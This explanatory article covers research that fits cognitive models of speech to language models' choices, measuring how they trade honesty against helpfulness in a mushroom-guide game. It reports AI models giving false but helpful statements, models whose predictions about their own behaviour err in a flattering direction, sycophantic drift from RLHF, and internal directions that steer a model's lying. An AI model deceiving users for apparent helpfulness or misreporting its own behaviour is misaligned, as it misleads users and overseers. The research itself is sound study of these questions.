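# Using psychological models of human behaviour to measure the conversational values of language models

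## What are conversational values, and what would it mean for a language model to have internalised them?

Conversational values are the things a speaker weighs when choosing what to say, such as the truth and the listener's needs and feelings. Psychologists have built mathematical descriptions, called cognitive models, of how people weigh them. Since 2024, researchers have used them to study how language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, balance the same values.

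These values usually agree, and nobody notices them. They conflict when a friend has baked an awful cake and asks how it tastes, because the speaker wants to tell the truth but also cares about the friend. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce the problem in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. In the human experiment they build on, people trying to be both informative and kind about a one-star cake tended to use indirect phrases such as "not amazing", which is true but conveys much less than the speaker knows.

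People can also put usefulness before truth when nobody's feelings are at stake. In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002) had experimenters ask strangers for the time. Only 20% of exact answers should be multiples of five minutes, so the excess over 20% gives an estimate of how many people round. Among students at a Paris university, 97% of those with analogue watches rounded. Rounding may have saved them effort, since a dial usually marks only the fives, but 57% of those with digital watches also rounded, even though reading the digits aloud would have been less work. In a Lille shopping centre, the share who rounded fell from 94% to 49% when the man asking held up a watch and explained that it was going wrong. By the same formula, rounding also fell from about 97% to 75% when the asker mentioned an appointment that was soon. The researchers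 interpret these results as evidence that speakers consider what the listener will do with the answer and are exact where it matters. In their view, rounding is "not a lie", though it does depart from strict truthfulness.

### Grice's maxims

The standard vocabulary for conversational values comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) proposed that people who talk to each other follow a cooperative principle, meaning that each makes the contribution that the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice grouped more specific rules, called maxims, into four categories under this principle, and compared each category to practical work that two people do together.

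| Category | What the speaker should do | Grice's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more | Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects four, rather than two or six |
| Quality | Say nothing you believe false, and nothing for which you lack adequate evidence | Someone who needs sugar for a cake does not expect salt |
| Relation | Be relevant | Someone mixing a cake does not expect a good book |
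| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | A helper should make plain what he is contributing, and get on with it |

Grice saw that the maxims can clash. A speaker may be unable to give all the information a listener needs without saying something they have too little evidence for. He also thought some maxims were more urgent than others, since people forgive long-windedness more readily than lying. He considered leaving the rule against falsehood off the list, because the other maxims apply only once everyone assumes that speakers are following it. The experiments on telling the time were meant to challenge the priority Grice gave to truthfulness. Sperber and Deirdre Wilson have argued that Grice's principles follow from more general ones about relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists this criticism among the main responses to his theory.

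AI developers more often speak of honesty and helpfulness. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) match honesty to Grice's maxim of Quality and helpfulness to his maxim of Relation. They define both terms narrowly. A statement is honest if it is true of the situation, which drops Grice's requirement of adequate evidence, and helpful if it puts the listener in a better position to choose between options. Grice never defined relevance that way, and said he found the question exceedingly difficult, but the definition fits his remark that his scheme needed widening to cover talk that influences what other people do.

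Grice's conversational maxims don't include kindness. He mentions "Be polite" in passing, as one of the aesthetic, social and moral rules that speakers also observe, but leaves it off his list because he had tied the list to the efficient exchange of information. To explain what people say about a bad cake, for example, we have to add kindness to the maxims.

### How human habits could enter a language model

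Grice's "dull but adequate" explanation of why people follow the maxims was that they learned to in childhood and never lost the habit. He hoped for a better explanation, that following the maxims is reasonable for anyone who cares about the goals of conversation. For a language model, habit is the natural explanation to start with, because the model can acquire human habits at several points.

Developers first pretrain a large network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. That text contains many rounded numbers, tactful reviews and arguments about lying, and a network that predicts it well must pick up some of its regularities. Liu and colleagues suggest that this alone may lead language models to partly encode conversational norms.

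Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers, developers train a scoring network to predict which answer people will prefer, and they then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Nobody has to specify how much truth an assistant may give up for tact, because the raters' preferences already imply a trade-off, though not necessarily a good one. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF fits language models to Grice's maxims as measured by user satisfaction, so that "be relevant" shifts towards "say what pleases". The paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure the trade-off, but it identifies a way that training could pass on people's wish to hear nice things as well as their habit of saying them.

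After training, an operator can still add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the language model receives before the conversation. It may state a value, for instance by describing an assistant that wants to make people feel good. The instruction doesn't change the network, so its effect depends on what the network has already learned about how kind or blunt people talk. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025) reports that such instructions affect language models more than they affect people.

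Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, could shift the model towards helpfulness without any change to its training. To work out what would help a listener, a speaker has to infer what the listener believes and will do next, and psychologists have evidence that people find this effortful. Checking whether a sentence is true doesn't require this inference.

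### Three senses of "internalised"

Liu and colleagues write that their findings reveal the conversational values "internalized by LLMs". Saying that a model has internalized a value can be a weak claim or a much stronger one, so it helps to name the different claims.

In the **behavioural** sense, a language model has internalised a value if its choices match a certain pattern. For example, it might become more willing to make a false statement as the statement becomes more useful, as people do. This definition does not specify what produces the pattern, so a long enough list of recorded human answers, with a rule for looking them up, would also meet it.

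The **predictive** sense requires a stable weighting. Researchers estimate from some situations how much weight the language model gives to, say, truth relative to kindness, and the estimate then has to predict its choices in other situations. Murthy and colleagues ran a check of this kind on held-out answers. Their fitted numbers gave a mean squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for random numbers. The difference is real, but random numbers are a weak baseline, and the held-out answers came from the same task. The check therefore shows that the weighting predicts further answers of the same sort, but not whether it predicts choices in a new kind of conversation.

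There is some reason to doubt that language models weigh conversational values consistently. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports that the values language models express are inconsistent across use cases and domains. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered the same queries five times at a low-randomness setting. Both were highly consistent on mathematics, but on a subjective task each model's repeated answers disagreed for more than half of the queries. That task was predicting the emoji for a tweet, which is quite different from being honest or tactful. Answers can also vary when the weighting of values is fixed. A person who cares equally about truth and tact may describe the same cake differently on different days. Stronger evidence against internalised values would be a weighting that changes whenever the topic or wording does.

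In the **causal** sense, a language model has internalised a value if something inside its network represents the value and changing that representation changes the model's choices. Testing this requires access to the network's internal activity. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied ten broad human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as benevolence and power. They collected answers to about 26,000 real user queries and had another language model sort the answers by whether they expressed a given value. They then subtracted the network's average internal activity in one group from its average in the other, which gave a direction in the network's internal space. When they pushed the activity along that direction, the language model expressed the value more strongly. They derived one such direction from answers given without a system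 prompt and another from answers given under a prompt that named the value. The two directions only partly overlapped, which suggests that the network represents a value somewhat differently when it is told to express it than when it does so by default.

Schwartz's values are not conversational values, but *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) studies something closer. It identifies internal directions that can be used to make a language model more or less prone to white lies as opposed to malicious ones, and to lies by omission as opposed to outright false statements. Something like tact can therefore be adjusted from inside the model. But the tests used system prompts that called for each type of lie, so it is unclear whether a language model's ordinary choice between tact and truth depends on these directions.

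Researchers who fit cognitive models to language models usually test whether values are internalised in the behavioural sense, and occasionally go some way towards testing the predictive sense. They tend to describe their results in terms that imply one sense further than their evidence supports. Liu and colleagues recorded language models' choices, compared them with people's and summarised them with a fitted weight. Murthy and colleagues fitted equations to multiple-choice answers, and although they write of language models' "representations" of value trade-offs, they did not look for any inside the networks.

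### Four ways of assessing values

The oldest approach is to score each value on its own. TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark that Liu and colleagues give as an example, tests whether a language model repeats falsehoods that are common among people. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) similarly tests one maxim at a time, using pairs of replies in which one reply breaks the maxim. If Thomas is asked what he did at the weekend, he may say that he went to the zoo, but "My socks are green" violates Relation. The politeness items show a limitation of this approach. In one, Thomas wants to know whether Joan likes his new haircut, and "It looks nice" counts as correct while "It looks awful" counts as a violation. The item doesn't specify what Joan thinks. If she hates the haircut, the polite answer breaks the maxim of Quality, and a test that scores only politeness cannot detect this.

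A second approach has raters, either people or another AI system, judge the replies. *Not What, But How* (2026) uses an AI judge to give each reply a separate yes or no for each of Grice's four maxims. This approach has the considerable advantage of working on free conversation. But the separate labels don't show which maxims the language model would sacrifice for others. The label for Quality also records whether a reply appears genuine and reliable in style, not whether it is factually correct, so a confident falsehood could pass.

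Researchers can give a language model a values questionnaire directly. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Han and colleagues used among their tests, comes in versions of 40 and 57 items with a six-point scale that starts at "Not like me at all". But the answers are a poor basis for claims about what a language model will say in conversation. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how language models behaved in nine evaluations, on matters such as bias, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who disagrees, and then had them predict their own behaviour. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was close to zero (+0.04), and rose only to +0.09 when the question was framed as a conflict between the language model's stated values. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pushback on any school or university subject,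 but it did, more often on some subjects than on others. Self-reports also erred in a flattering direction, with language models admitting to less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that other researchers have found stated values informative in particular settings.

One way to measure a language model's conversational values is to fit a cognitive model to its choices. Researchers write equations for a speaker who picks words according to how well they serve several goals, with an adjustable weight on each goal. They put the language model in situations where different words serve different goals, and look for the weights that make the equations best reproduce its choices. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the language model plays a tour guide who advises tourists on which mushrooms to pick, and some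 of the available statements are false but steer the tourist to a tasty one. Fitting the equations to its choices gives a single number, λ, which runs from 0 for a speaker who cares only about honesty to 1 for a speaker who cares only about helpfulness.

This approach has the advantage of measuring the trade-off itself. A language model could score 90% on a test of truthfulness and 90% on a test of helpfulness, and those scores wouldn't show what it does when it can have only one of the two. People have done the same task, so their λ can be compared directly with the language model's. The equations also contain a separate number for how reliably the speaker acts on its weighting, which helps to distinguish an erratic speaker from a balanced one. A fitted weighting also predicts choices outside the data it was fitted to, so new data can show that it is wrong.

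However, the method cannot detect goals that its equations leave out. Murthy and colleagues concede that the goals in their equations come from studies of people and may not be the ones that best describe a language model. Suppose a language model picks "not amazing" merely because the phrase is common in online reviews of mediocre cakes. Fitting the equations would still produce a weight for truth and a weight for kindness, because those are the quantities the equations are set up to estimate.

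## How can a choice of words be turned into a measurement of values?

Liu and colleagues and Murthy and colleagues both fitted versions of the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model to language models' choices. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the model in 2012.

### The Rational Speech Act model

An RSA model describes a speaker who knows something that a listener doesn't. The speaker picks words by working out how the listener would interpret them, so the calculation begins with the listener's interpretation.

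The simplest kind is the literal listener, who takes every statement at face value. This listener starts with a probability for each way the world might be, and on hearing a statement rules out every possibility in which it is false. For example, suppose a tourist is in a forest where mushrooms come in three colours and three patterns, and each of these six features changes a mushroom's taste score by a whole number from −2 to +2. A tourist who knows nothing more faces 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sets of values, all equally likely. If a guide says "Spotted is +1", 3,125 remain possible.

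The speaker then gives each possible statement a utility, a number for how well it serves their goals. In the standard RSA model the goal is to inform, and a statement's utility is the logarithm of the probability the listener assigns to the truth after hearing it. The version in *Are Narrow Focus Exhaustivity Inferences Bayesian Inferences?* also subtracts a penalty for utterances that take more effort. Without that penalty, every true statement the forest guide can make about a feature is equally good, because each raises the probability of the truth from 1 in 15,625 to 1 in 3,125. The guide would therefore be willing to tell a tourist what green is worth even when no green mushroom is in sight. A false statement cuts the probability of the truth to zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the guide never makes one.

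The last step turns utilities into probabilities with what is known as the softmax rule:

P(statement) ∝ exp(β_S × utility)

The rule multiplies each statement's utility by β_S, the speaker's optimality, then raises e (about 2.718) to that power and divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one of two possible statements has a utility 1 point higher than the other, the speaker picks the better one 50% of the time when β_S is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

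*Reasoning in Reference Games* justifies probabilistic rules on practical grounds, because they leave room for errors in noisy data. A rule under which speakers always made the best choice would be simpler, but one participant's slip would refute it. *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* gives a psychological reason: people prefer the best message but occasionally depart from it because their cognitive abilities are limited. Softmax also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, so even a speaker's errors provide some information about what they care about.

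Full RSA models add a listener who reasons about why the speaker chose those words over others. The equations for honesty and helpfulness leave this listener out, which is a significant simplification. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) describes research in which adults discounted testimony according to the speaker's intentions, and even young children often gave more weight to an informant's intentions than to their competence. A guide who expected tourists to be this wary would have less to gain from lying.

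### Separating honesty from helpfulness

In the classic games for studying communication, an honest speaker and a helpful one behave the same way. In the signaling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, one action is right and all the others are equally wrong. The speaker knows the right action, so telling the listener the truth amounts to telling them what to do. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) simulated three speakers in a game of this kind. They behaved identically, even though one wanted the listener to have accurate beliefs, one wanted the listener to take the single best action, and one wanted to maximize the listener's expected reward.

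The solution was the signaling-bandits game, named after the "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem about choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Each option's payoff is the sum of the values of its features. The speaker knows all the values but can make a claim about only one feature, and the listener then has to choose between a few particular options. Because the claim is general and the decision is specific, a true claim can be useless to the listener while a false one helps.

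In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) used the game in experiments with people and built a speaker model with two utilities, truthfulness and relevance. Liu and colleagues reuse the equations but call the utilities honesty and helpfulness.

Honesty is scored +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Replacing minus infinity with −1 makes the penalty for lying finite, so a speaker might still lie if other goals outweigh it.

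Helpfulness is the reward that the listener can expect to get after hearing the statement. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. The listener believes the statement and estimates what each option is worth. Any feature that the speaker didn't mention counts as 0, because that is the average of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2.
2. The listener chooses by a softmax rule of their own, with a reliability of β_L.
3. The speaker, who knows the true values, multiplies each option's real payoff by the probability that the listener picks it, and adds up the results.

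The weight λ mixes the two:

Utility = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

The speaker then chooses between statements by the softmax rule, with this combined utility and an optimality of β_S.

### A worked example

Suppose green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A tourist has to pick one of three mushrooms: a red spotted one (worth +1), a red solid one (0) or a blue striped one (−3). The tourist's reliability, β_L, is 3.

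If the guide truthfully says "Spotted is +1", the tourist expects 1 point from the red spotted mushroom and 0 from each of the other two. The softmax weights are e³, or about 20.1, for the red spotted mushroom and 1 for each of the others. The tourist therefore picks the red spotted mushroom 91% of the time and each of the others about 4.5% of the time. The expected reward is 0.909 × 1 + 0.045 × 0 + 0.045 × (−3), or about 0.77.

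The false statement "Spotted is +2" raises the first weight to e⁶, or about 403. The tourist then picks the best mushroom 99.5% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.99. "Red is 0" is true, but the tourist already assumed it, so they choose at random, for an expected reward of (1 + 0 − 3) ÷ 3, or −0.67. After the false statement "Red is +1", the tourist picks each of the two red mushrooms 49% of the time and the awful blue one 2% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.41.

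The table shows how often a guide limited to these four statements would make each one, if β_S is 3.

| Statement | Helpfulness | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spotted is +1" (true) | 0.77 | 50% | 70% | 82% | 60% | 31% |
| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.99 | under 1% | 1% | 6% | 30% | 58% |
| "Red is 0" (true) | −0.67 | 50% | 29% | 10% | 2% | under 1% |
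| "Red is +1" (false) | 0.41 | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 8% | 10% |

A guide who cares only about honesty is equally likely to say the useful true thing and the useless one. At λ = 0.5 the combined utilities are 0.89, −0.01, 0.17 and −0.29, in the order of the table, and the guide says the useful true thing 82% of the time. At λ = 1 exaggeration becomes the most common choice.

A true statement and a false one differ by 2 in honesty, so the false one has the higher utility when it gains the listener more than 2(1 − λ) ÷ λ extra points. At λ = 0.5, a lie has to gain the tourist more than 2 extra points. The false statement "Red is +1" gains 1.08 points over the true "Red is 0", so it has the higher utility once λ passes about 0.65. The false "Spotted is +2" gains only 0.21 over the true "Spotted is +1", so λ has to pass about 0.90.

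λ weighs truth against points on the scale of this particular game, so a λ of 0.5 does not show that a speaker cares equally about honesty and helpfulness in any absolute sense. If every mushroom's value doubled and the tourist's choices stayed the same, each lie would gain twice as many points, and a guide with the same λ would lie more often.

The thresholds also depend on how reliable the guide thinks the tourist is. Exaggerating helps only because the tourist sometimes picks a worse mushroom after hearing the truth. With β_L at 1, the tourist picks the best mushroom only 58% of the time after the truthful statement and 79% of the time after the exaggeration. The gain from exaggerating rises to 0.53, and exaggerating becomes worthwhile at a λ of about 0.79. With β_L at 10, the gain almost disappears. A guide who exaggerates may care little about truth or may think that tourists are careless,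 so researchers have to estimate β_L along with λ.

### From choices back to λ

Reading the table from left to right gives predictions from a known λ, while measurement infers λ from observed choices. Suppose a guide faces this patch ten times, saying "Spotted is +1" seven times and "Spotted is +2" three times. The probability of those choices under a given λ is the product of the ten individual probabilities. This product is about 17 times as high at λ = 0.8 as at λ = 0.5, about 15 times as high as at λ = 1, and more than 30,000 times as high as at λ = 0.2. With β_S and β_L fixed at 3, the best estimate of λ is about 0.77.

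The guide's most frequent choice is "Spotted is +1" at both λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.8, so it does little to distinguish them. The two cases differ in what the guide says the rest of the time, which is a useless truth in one and a helpful exaggeration in the other.

The guide's reliability, β_S, is also unknown, and it can be confused with λ. A guide with β_S = 1 and λ = 0.52 would produce the same seven-to-three ratio between the two statements about spots as a guide with β_S = 3 and λ near 0.77. But the first guide would also talk about red more than a third of the time, compared with about 9% for the second. The first guide has about a 1% chance of making ten choices without mentioning red, while the second has a 37% chance. Offering several kinds of statement therefore helps to separate what a speaker values from how consistently they act on it.

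Real fits use many patches and all 30 possible statements (six features times five values). Liu and colleagues followed Sumers and colleagues in using a grid search. They tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and values of β_S and β_L from 1 to 10 in steps of 1, which makes 2,100 combinations. For each combination, they calculated how probable all the observed choices would be. Researchers can then report the combination that makes the data most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate) or an average over all combinations, weighted towards those that fit better (the posterior mean). The two are close when plenty of data bears on λ, but the posterior mean moves towards the middle of the range when little does.

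A speaker can have a λ above 0 without lying. "Spotted is +1" and "Red is 0" have equal honesty scores, so any consistent preference between them has to come from helpfulness. At λ = 0.2, for example, the guide in the table makes a false statement only about 1% of the time, but says the useful truth more than twice as often as the useless one. When speakers can choose any statement, λ therefore reflects both how much they try to pick the most useful truth and how willing they are to say something false.

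A guide who can use the full list also has little need to lie in the example patch. The true statement "Striped is −1" steers the tourist away from the blue mushroom as well as the false "Red is +1" does, and the true "Blue is −2" does it slightly better, with an expected reward of 0.50. A direct test of what people will sacrifice has to remove these alternatives.

### What people did

Sumers and colleagues therefore ran two experiments. In the first, a free-choice task, participants played the guide and could send any of the 30 statements. In the second, an endorsement task, they saw a patch and one statement, and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. Many of these statements were false but helpful, or true but unhelpful. In the version that Liu and colleagues adapted, a silent guide leaves the tourist to choose at random, so refusing to say "Red is +1" in the example patch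 would leave the tourist about a point worse off on average.

Both experiments had three sets of instructions, which favoured truth, relevance, or neither. In Liu and colleagues' adaptation for language models, the guide who favours truth must teach facts about mushrooms and say only true things. The guide who favours helpfulness must get tourists to choose tasty ones and is told, "You are allowed to lie." All the mushrooms are edible, so a tourist risks only a bad taste.

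Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, part of a code library that formalises linguistic theories, lists the maximum-likelihood values of λ for the human participants. The third column below converts the free-choice values into the number of points a lie would have to gain over a true statement, using the formula from the worked example.

| Instructions | λ, free choice | Gain needed for a lie | λ, endorsement |
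|---|---|---|---|
| Favour truth | 0.35 | 3.7 points | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 1.6 points | 0.75 |
| Favour relevance | 0.85 | 0.35 points | 0.90 |

The values under neutral instructions are the usual human baseline. Neither is close to 0 or 1, and Sumers and colleagues concluded from the free-choice task that people pursue truth and usefulness together. In the endorsement task, which was a sharper test, people under neutral instructions became more willing to endorse a false statement as it became more helpful. Sumers and colleagues describe this as a graded trade-off rather than a strict priority for either value. If people had put truth first and considered usefulness only when choosing between true statements, they would have refused false statements however helpful these were.

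Instructions had a large effect on λ, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.90 on the same task. This suggests that λ describes how people understand their job at least as much as their character. Someone who believes a guide's job is to teach will behave differently from someone who believes it is to get tourists a good meal.

The two neutral values are harder to explain. If people had one stable weighting and the equations were right, λ would be about the same in both tasks, because the calculation already accounts for which options are available. But λ was 0.55 in one task and 0.75 in the other. Perhaps people feel less responsible for approving a ready-made falsehood than for composing one, or perhaps they dislike leaving a tourist to guess for reasons that the equations omit. Since a human λ doesn't transfer neatly between two versions of the mushroom game, a language model's λ should be compared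 with a human λ from the same version.

People also seem to have preferred positive statements. Linglib includes an optional cost for statements with negative values, based on the free-choice task responses that the main equations failed to predict. Liu and colleagues' equations have no cost term, which could make a guide seem to care less about truth than it does. For instance, "Red is +1" and "Striped is −1" are equally helpful in the example patch, so a guide might pick the false one only because it sounds nicer.

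Linglib treats the results as refuting relevance theory, Sperber and Wilson's account of communication, because the theory predicts a λ of 1. That conclusion depends on how far ahead the guide thinks. In 2021, Sumers and colleagues simulated a speaker who cared only about the listener's reward, across all 84 possible sets of three objects. When this speaker considered only the current choice, 36% of its statements were true. Its listeners earned 1.28 points on average, compared with 0.54 for listeners whose speaker chose true statements at random. But when listeners applied their new beliefs to other sets of objects, those who had heard the reward-focused speaker did slightly worse, earning 0.52 points compared with 0.54 for the others.

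When the simulated speaker then considered all nine objects at once, 53% of its statements were true, and a version that always picked the best available statement said only true things. So a guide who cares how the tourist will do at the next patch can be fairly truthful without valuing truth for its own sake. The experiments with people show that participants didn't maximise the tourist's immediate reward regardless of truth, but they don't rule out that some participants were being helpful over a longer period, which would show up in λ as honesty.

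Research on listeners also suggests that people will accept only so much falsehood for the sake of usefulness. Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Relevance Is Socially Rewarded, But Not at the Price of Accuracy*, ran two online experiments with 801 people on how they evaluate sources of information. They concluded that people reward relevance, but not when it sacrifices accuracy. A speaker with a reputation to protect has a reason to be honest that an anonymous guide in a one-off game lacks.

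### Is literal truth too narrow a measure of honesty?

Whether rounding the time is dishonest under the equations depends on what the words mean. Suppose it is 3:08 and someone says "ten past three". If that means exactly 3:10, the statement is false and scores −1, the same as saying it is six o'clock. If it means about 3:10, the statement is true and scores +1. People commonly use and understand round numbers as approximate, so the listener ends up with a true but slightly vague belief.

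Even on the strict reading, λ alone doesn't explain why people round. The exact time would normally serve the listener at least as well, so a speaker who rounds gives up honesty without being more helpful. Something else must favour the round number, such as being easier to say or understand, but Liu and colleagues' equations have no term for effort. Helpfulness does explain why people are more exact with a stranger who is setting a watch.

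A false statement about a mushroom is different from rounding. The tourist has no reason to hear "Spotted is +2" as "about +2", and the guide could have said "+1" just as easily. The guide exaggerates to make one choice more certain. "Red is +1" is even further from rounding. It resembles a parent telling a child that a cold stove is hot, a well-meant lie that keeps the child away from something bad but may mislead them later. The human λ of 0.75 is therefore decent evidence about well-meant lies when little is at stake, but much weaker evidence about the loose talk that makes up most everyday departures from exact truth.

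The definition has the opposite problem with statements that are true but misleading. Suppose the tourist has to choose between a blue spotted mushroom (−1), a red solid one (0) and a green striped one (+1). "Spotted is +1" is true, but a tourist who hears it picks the worst mushroom 91% of the time, for an expected reward of −0.86. Under the equations, the statement is fully honest and all the damage counts as unhelpfulness. Most people would call a guide who did this deliberately dishonest, because honesty in the ordinary sense depends on what a speaker is trying to make someone believe. Judgments of truth can also depend on intentions. Neuroscience News' *Intentions Matter* reports research in which people knew whether a claim was accurate, but whether they classified it as true or false was still influenced by whether they thought its source meant to inform or deceive.

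Liu and colleagues acknowledge that honesty in people covers more than this, including the pursuit of balanced information over time. But their narrow definition lets anyone judge honesty by checking whether a statement about a mushroom is true, without guessing what the speaker intended. This helps considerably with language models, whose intentions are much harder to establish than a person's.

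A less drastic change would be to score honesty by degrees. *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* describes speakers who prefer messages with a higher truth value, as well as speakers who only distinguish true from false. In the mushroom game, honesty could fall by half a point for each step between the stated value and the real one, so that the largest possible error, four steps, would still score −1. "Spotted is +2" would then lose half a point of honesty instead of two points, and would become worthwhile at a λ of about 0.70 instead of 0.90. The same statements from a guide who exaggerated half the time and told the truth the other half would produce very different values of λ under the two rules.

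## How do language models weigh honesty against helpfulness?

Liu and colleagues began this line of research in 2024 by giving the mushroom game to seven language models. Three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The other four were Meta's LLaMA 2 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, each in a base version, which only predicts text, and a chat version further trained with RLHF. Newer systems have since replaced all seven, so the results describe an earlier generation of assistants.

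### Free choice of statement

The first experiment was the free-choice task, with the same 30 possible statements. Liu and colleagues gave the language models the taste scores and the three mushrooms in the patch, and asked for a four-word message such as "Red is worth +1". For each patch, they collected 30 responses by asking only for the message and another 30 by asking for reasoning first. They shuffled the values and the order of the features, in case a language model favoured red or whichever feature came first.

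The table shows how often each language model's statements were true, how often they were helpful (meaning they raised the tourist's expected reward), and the fitted λ. In each cell, the first figure is without chain of thought and the second is with it.

| Language model | True | Helpful | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% → 96% | 66% → 73% | 0.15 → 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 90% → 91% | 0.35 → 0.32 |
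| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% → 100% | 89% → 90% | 0.32 → 0.35 |
| LLaMA 2, base | 41% → 56% | 51% → 87% | 0.56 → 0.80 |
| LLaMA 2, chat | 59% → 57% | 74% → 94% | 0.68 → 0.90 |
| Mixtral, base | 63% → 55% | 61% → 60% | 0.55 → 0.65 |
| Mixtral, chat (Instruct) | 91% → 57% | 72% → 83% | 0.50 → 0.85 |

Only six of the 30 statements are true of any given forest, so a guide who chose at random would tell the truth 20% of the time. All seven models were truthful more often than that, and GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were truthful every time while still being helpful in about nine cases out of ten.

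Without chain of thought, the chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mixtral were both more truthful and more helpful than the base versions. λ rose in one pair and fell in the other, so RLHF did not shift the balance between honesty and helpfulness in a consistent direction. β_S, the reliability with which the speaker acts on its weighting, rose in both pairs, from 1 to 2 for LLaMA 2 and from 2 to 3 for Mixtral. In terms of the equations, RLHF mostly made the speaker more consistent. But with chain of thought, the gain in truthfulness almost disappeared. The chat versions told the truth 57% of the time, compared with 56% and 55% for the base versions.

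Chain of thought raised λ in six of the seven language models. Liu and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For four language models, the responses were more than 10¹⁵ times more probable if chain of thought increased λ than if λ stayed the same. The evidence for an increase was weak for base Mixtral and moderate for GPT-4 Turbo, while the evidence for GPT-4 strongly favoured no increase. With 30 responses per patch, there is enough data for a small effect to produce a huge Bayes factor. GPT-3.5 Turbo's factor was above 10¹⁵, but its λ only rose from 0.15 to 0.30 and it still told the truth 96% of the time.

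Liu and colleagues concluded that chain of thought makes models more helpful but often less honest. Truthfulness fell by a large amount only for Mixtral Instruct, from 91% to 57%, while base LLaMA 2 became more truthful. Even the Mixtral result is somewhat uncertain, because they discarded answers that didn't name exactly one feature and one value, which removed 37.5% of Mixtral Instruct's direct answers but only 6% of its chain-of-thought answers.

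Chain of thought changed the kind of falsehood more consistently. The share of false statements that helped the tourist rose from 48% to 81% for Mixtral Instruct and from 54% to 90% for LLaMA 2 chat. The sample answers that Liu and colleagues published suggest that this was not a deliberate trade of truth for usefulness. In one patch, the best mushroom was green and spotted, with green worth −1 and spotted worth +2. Mixtral Instruct's reasoning correctly identified this mushroom as the best, and its message was "Green is worth +1". If we assume a tourist with a reliability of 3, as in the worked example, this lie leads them to the best mushroom 91% of the time, while the true statement "Spotted is worth +2" would have done so 99.5% of the time.

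LLaMA 2 chat's published answer has the same flaw. It used the false claim that stripes were worth +2 to recommend a striped red mushroom, but another mushroom in the patch was also striped. The true statement "Red is worth +1" would have singled out the right one.

No value of λ makes either lie worthwhile, because a true statement was both more honest and more helpful. The equations have to treat such answers as errors, but errors that are usually helpful and often false still raise the fitted λ. A λ of 0.85 might therefore come from a language model that picks the right mushroom and then fails to check its message against the list of scores. Two published examples are too few to show how often this happened.

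In this experiment too, a λ close to the human value did not always mean better guidance. People given neutral instructions had a λ of 0.55, and the closest matches without chain of thought were the base versions of Mixtral and LLaMA 2, at 0.55 and 0.56. Yet 59% of base LLaMA 2's statements were false, and nearly half of them were no help. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were far better guides, and their values were close to the 0.35 of people told to favour truth.

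### Saying it or staying silent

The second experiment was the endorsement task, with patches and statements from the human study. Liu and colleagues doubted that language models could use a slider sensibly, so they asked the model many times whether it would say the statement or stay silent, and treated the share of times it chose to speak as its slider rating.

They also varied the instructions, as the human study had. The table gives λ for the three OpenAI models with chain of thought, including the housing and dining versions from the third experiment. The human values are best-fitting estimates and the models' values are averages over the possible values, so small differences shouldn't be taken seriously.

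| Speaker and setting | Favour truth | Neutral | Favour helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, mushrooms | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, mushrooms | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, housing | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, dining | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4, mushrooms | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, housing | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4, dining | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mushrooms | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
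| GPT-3.5 Turbo, housing | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, dining | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

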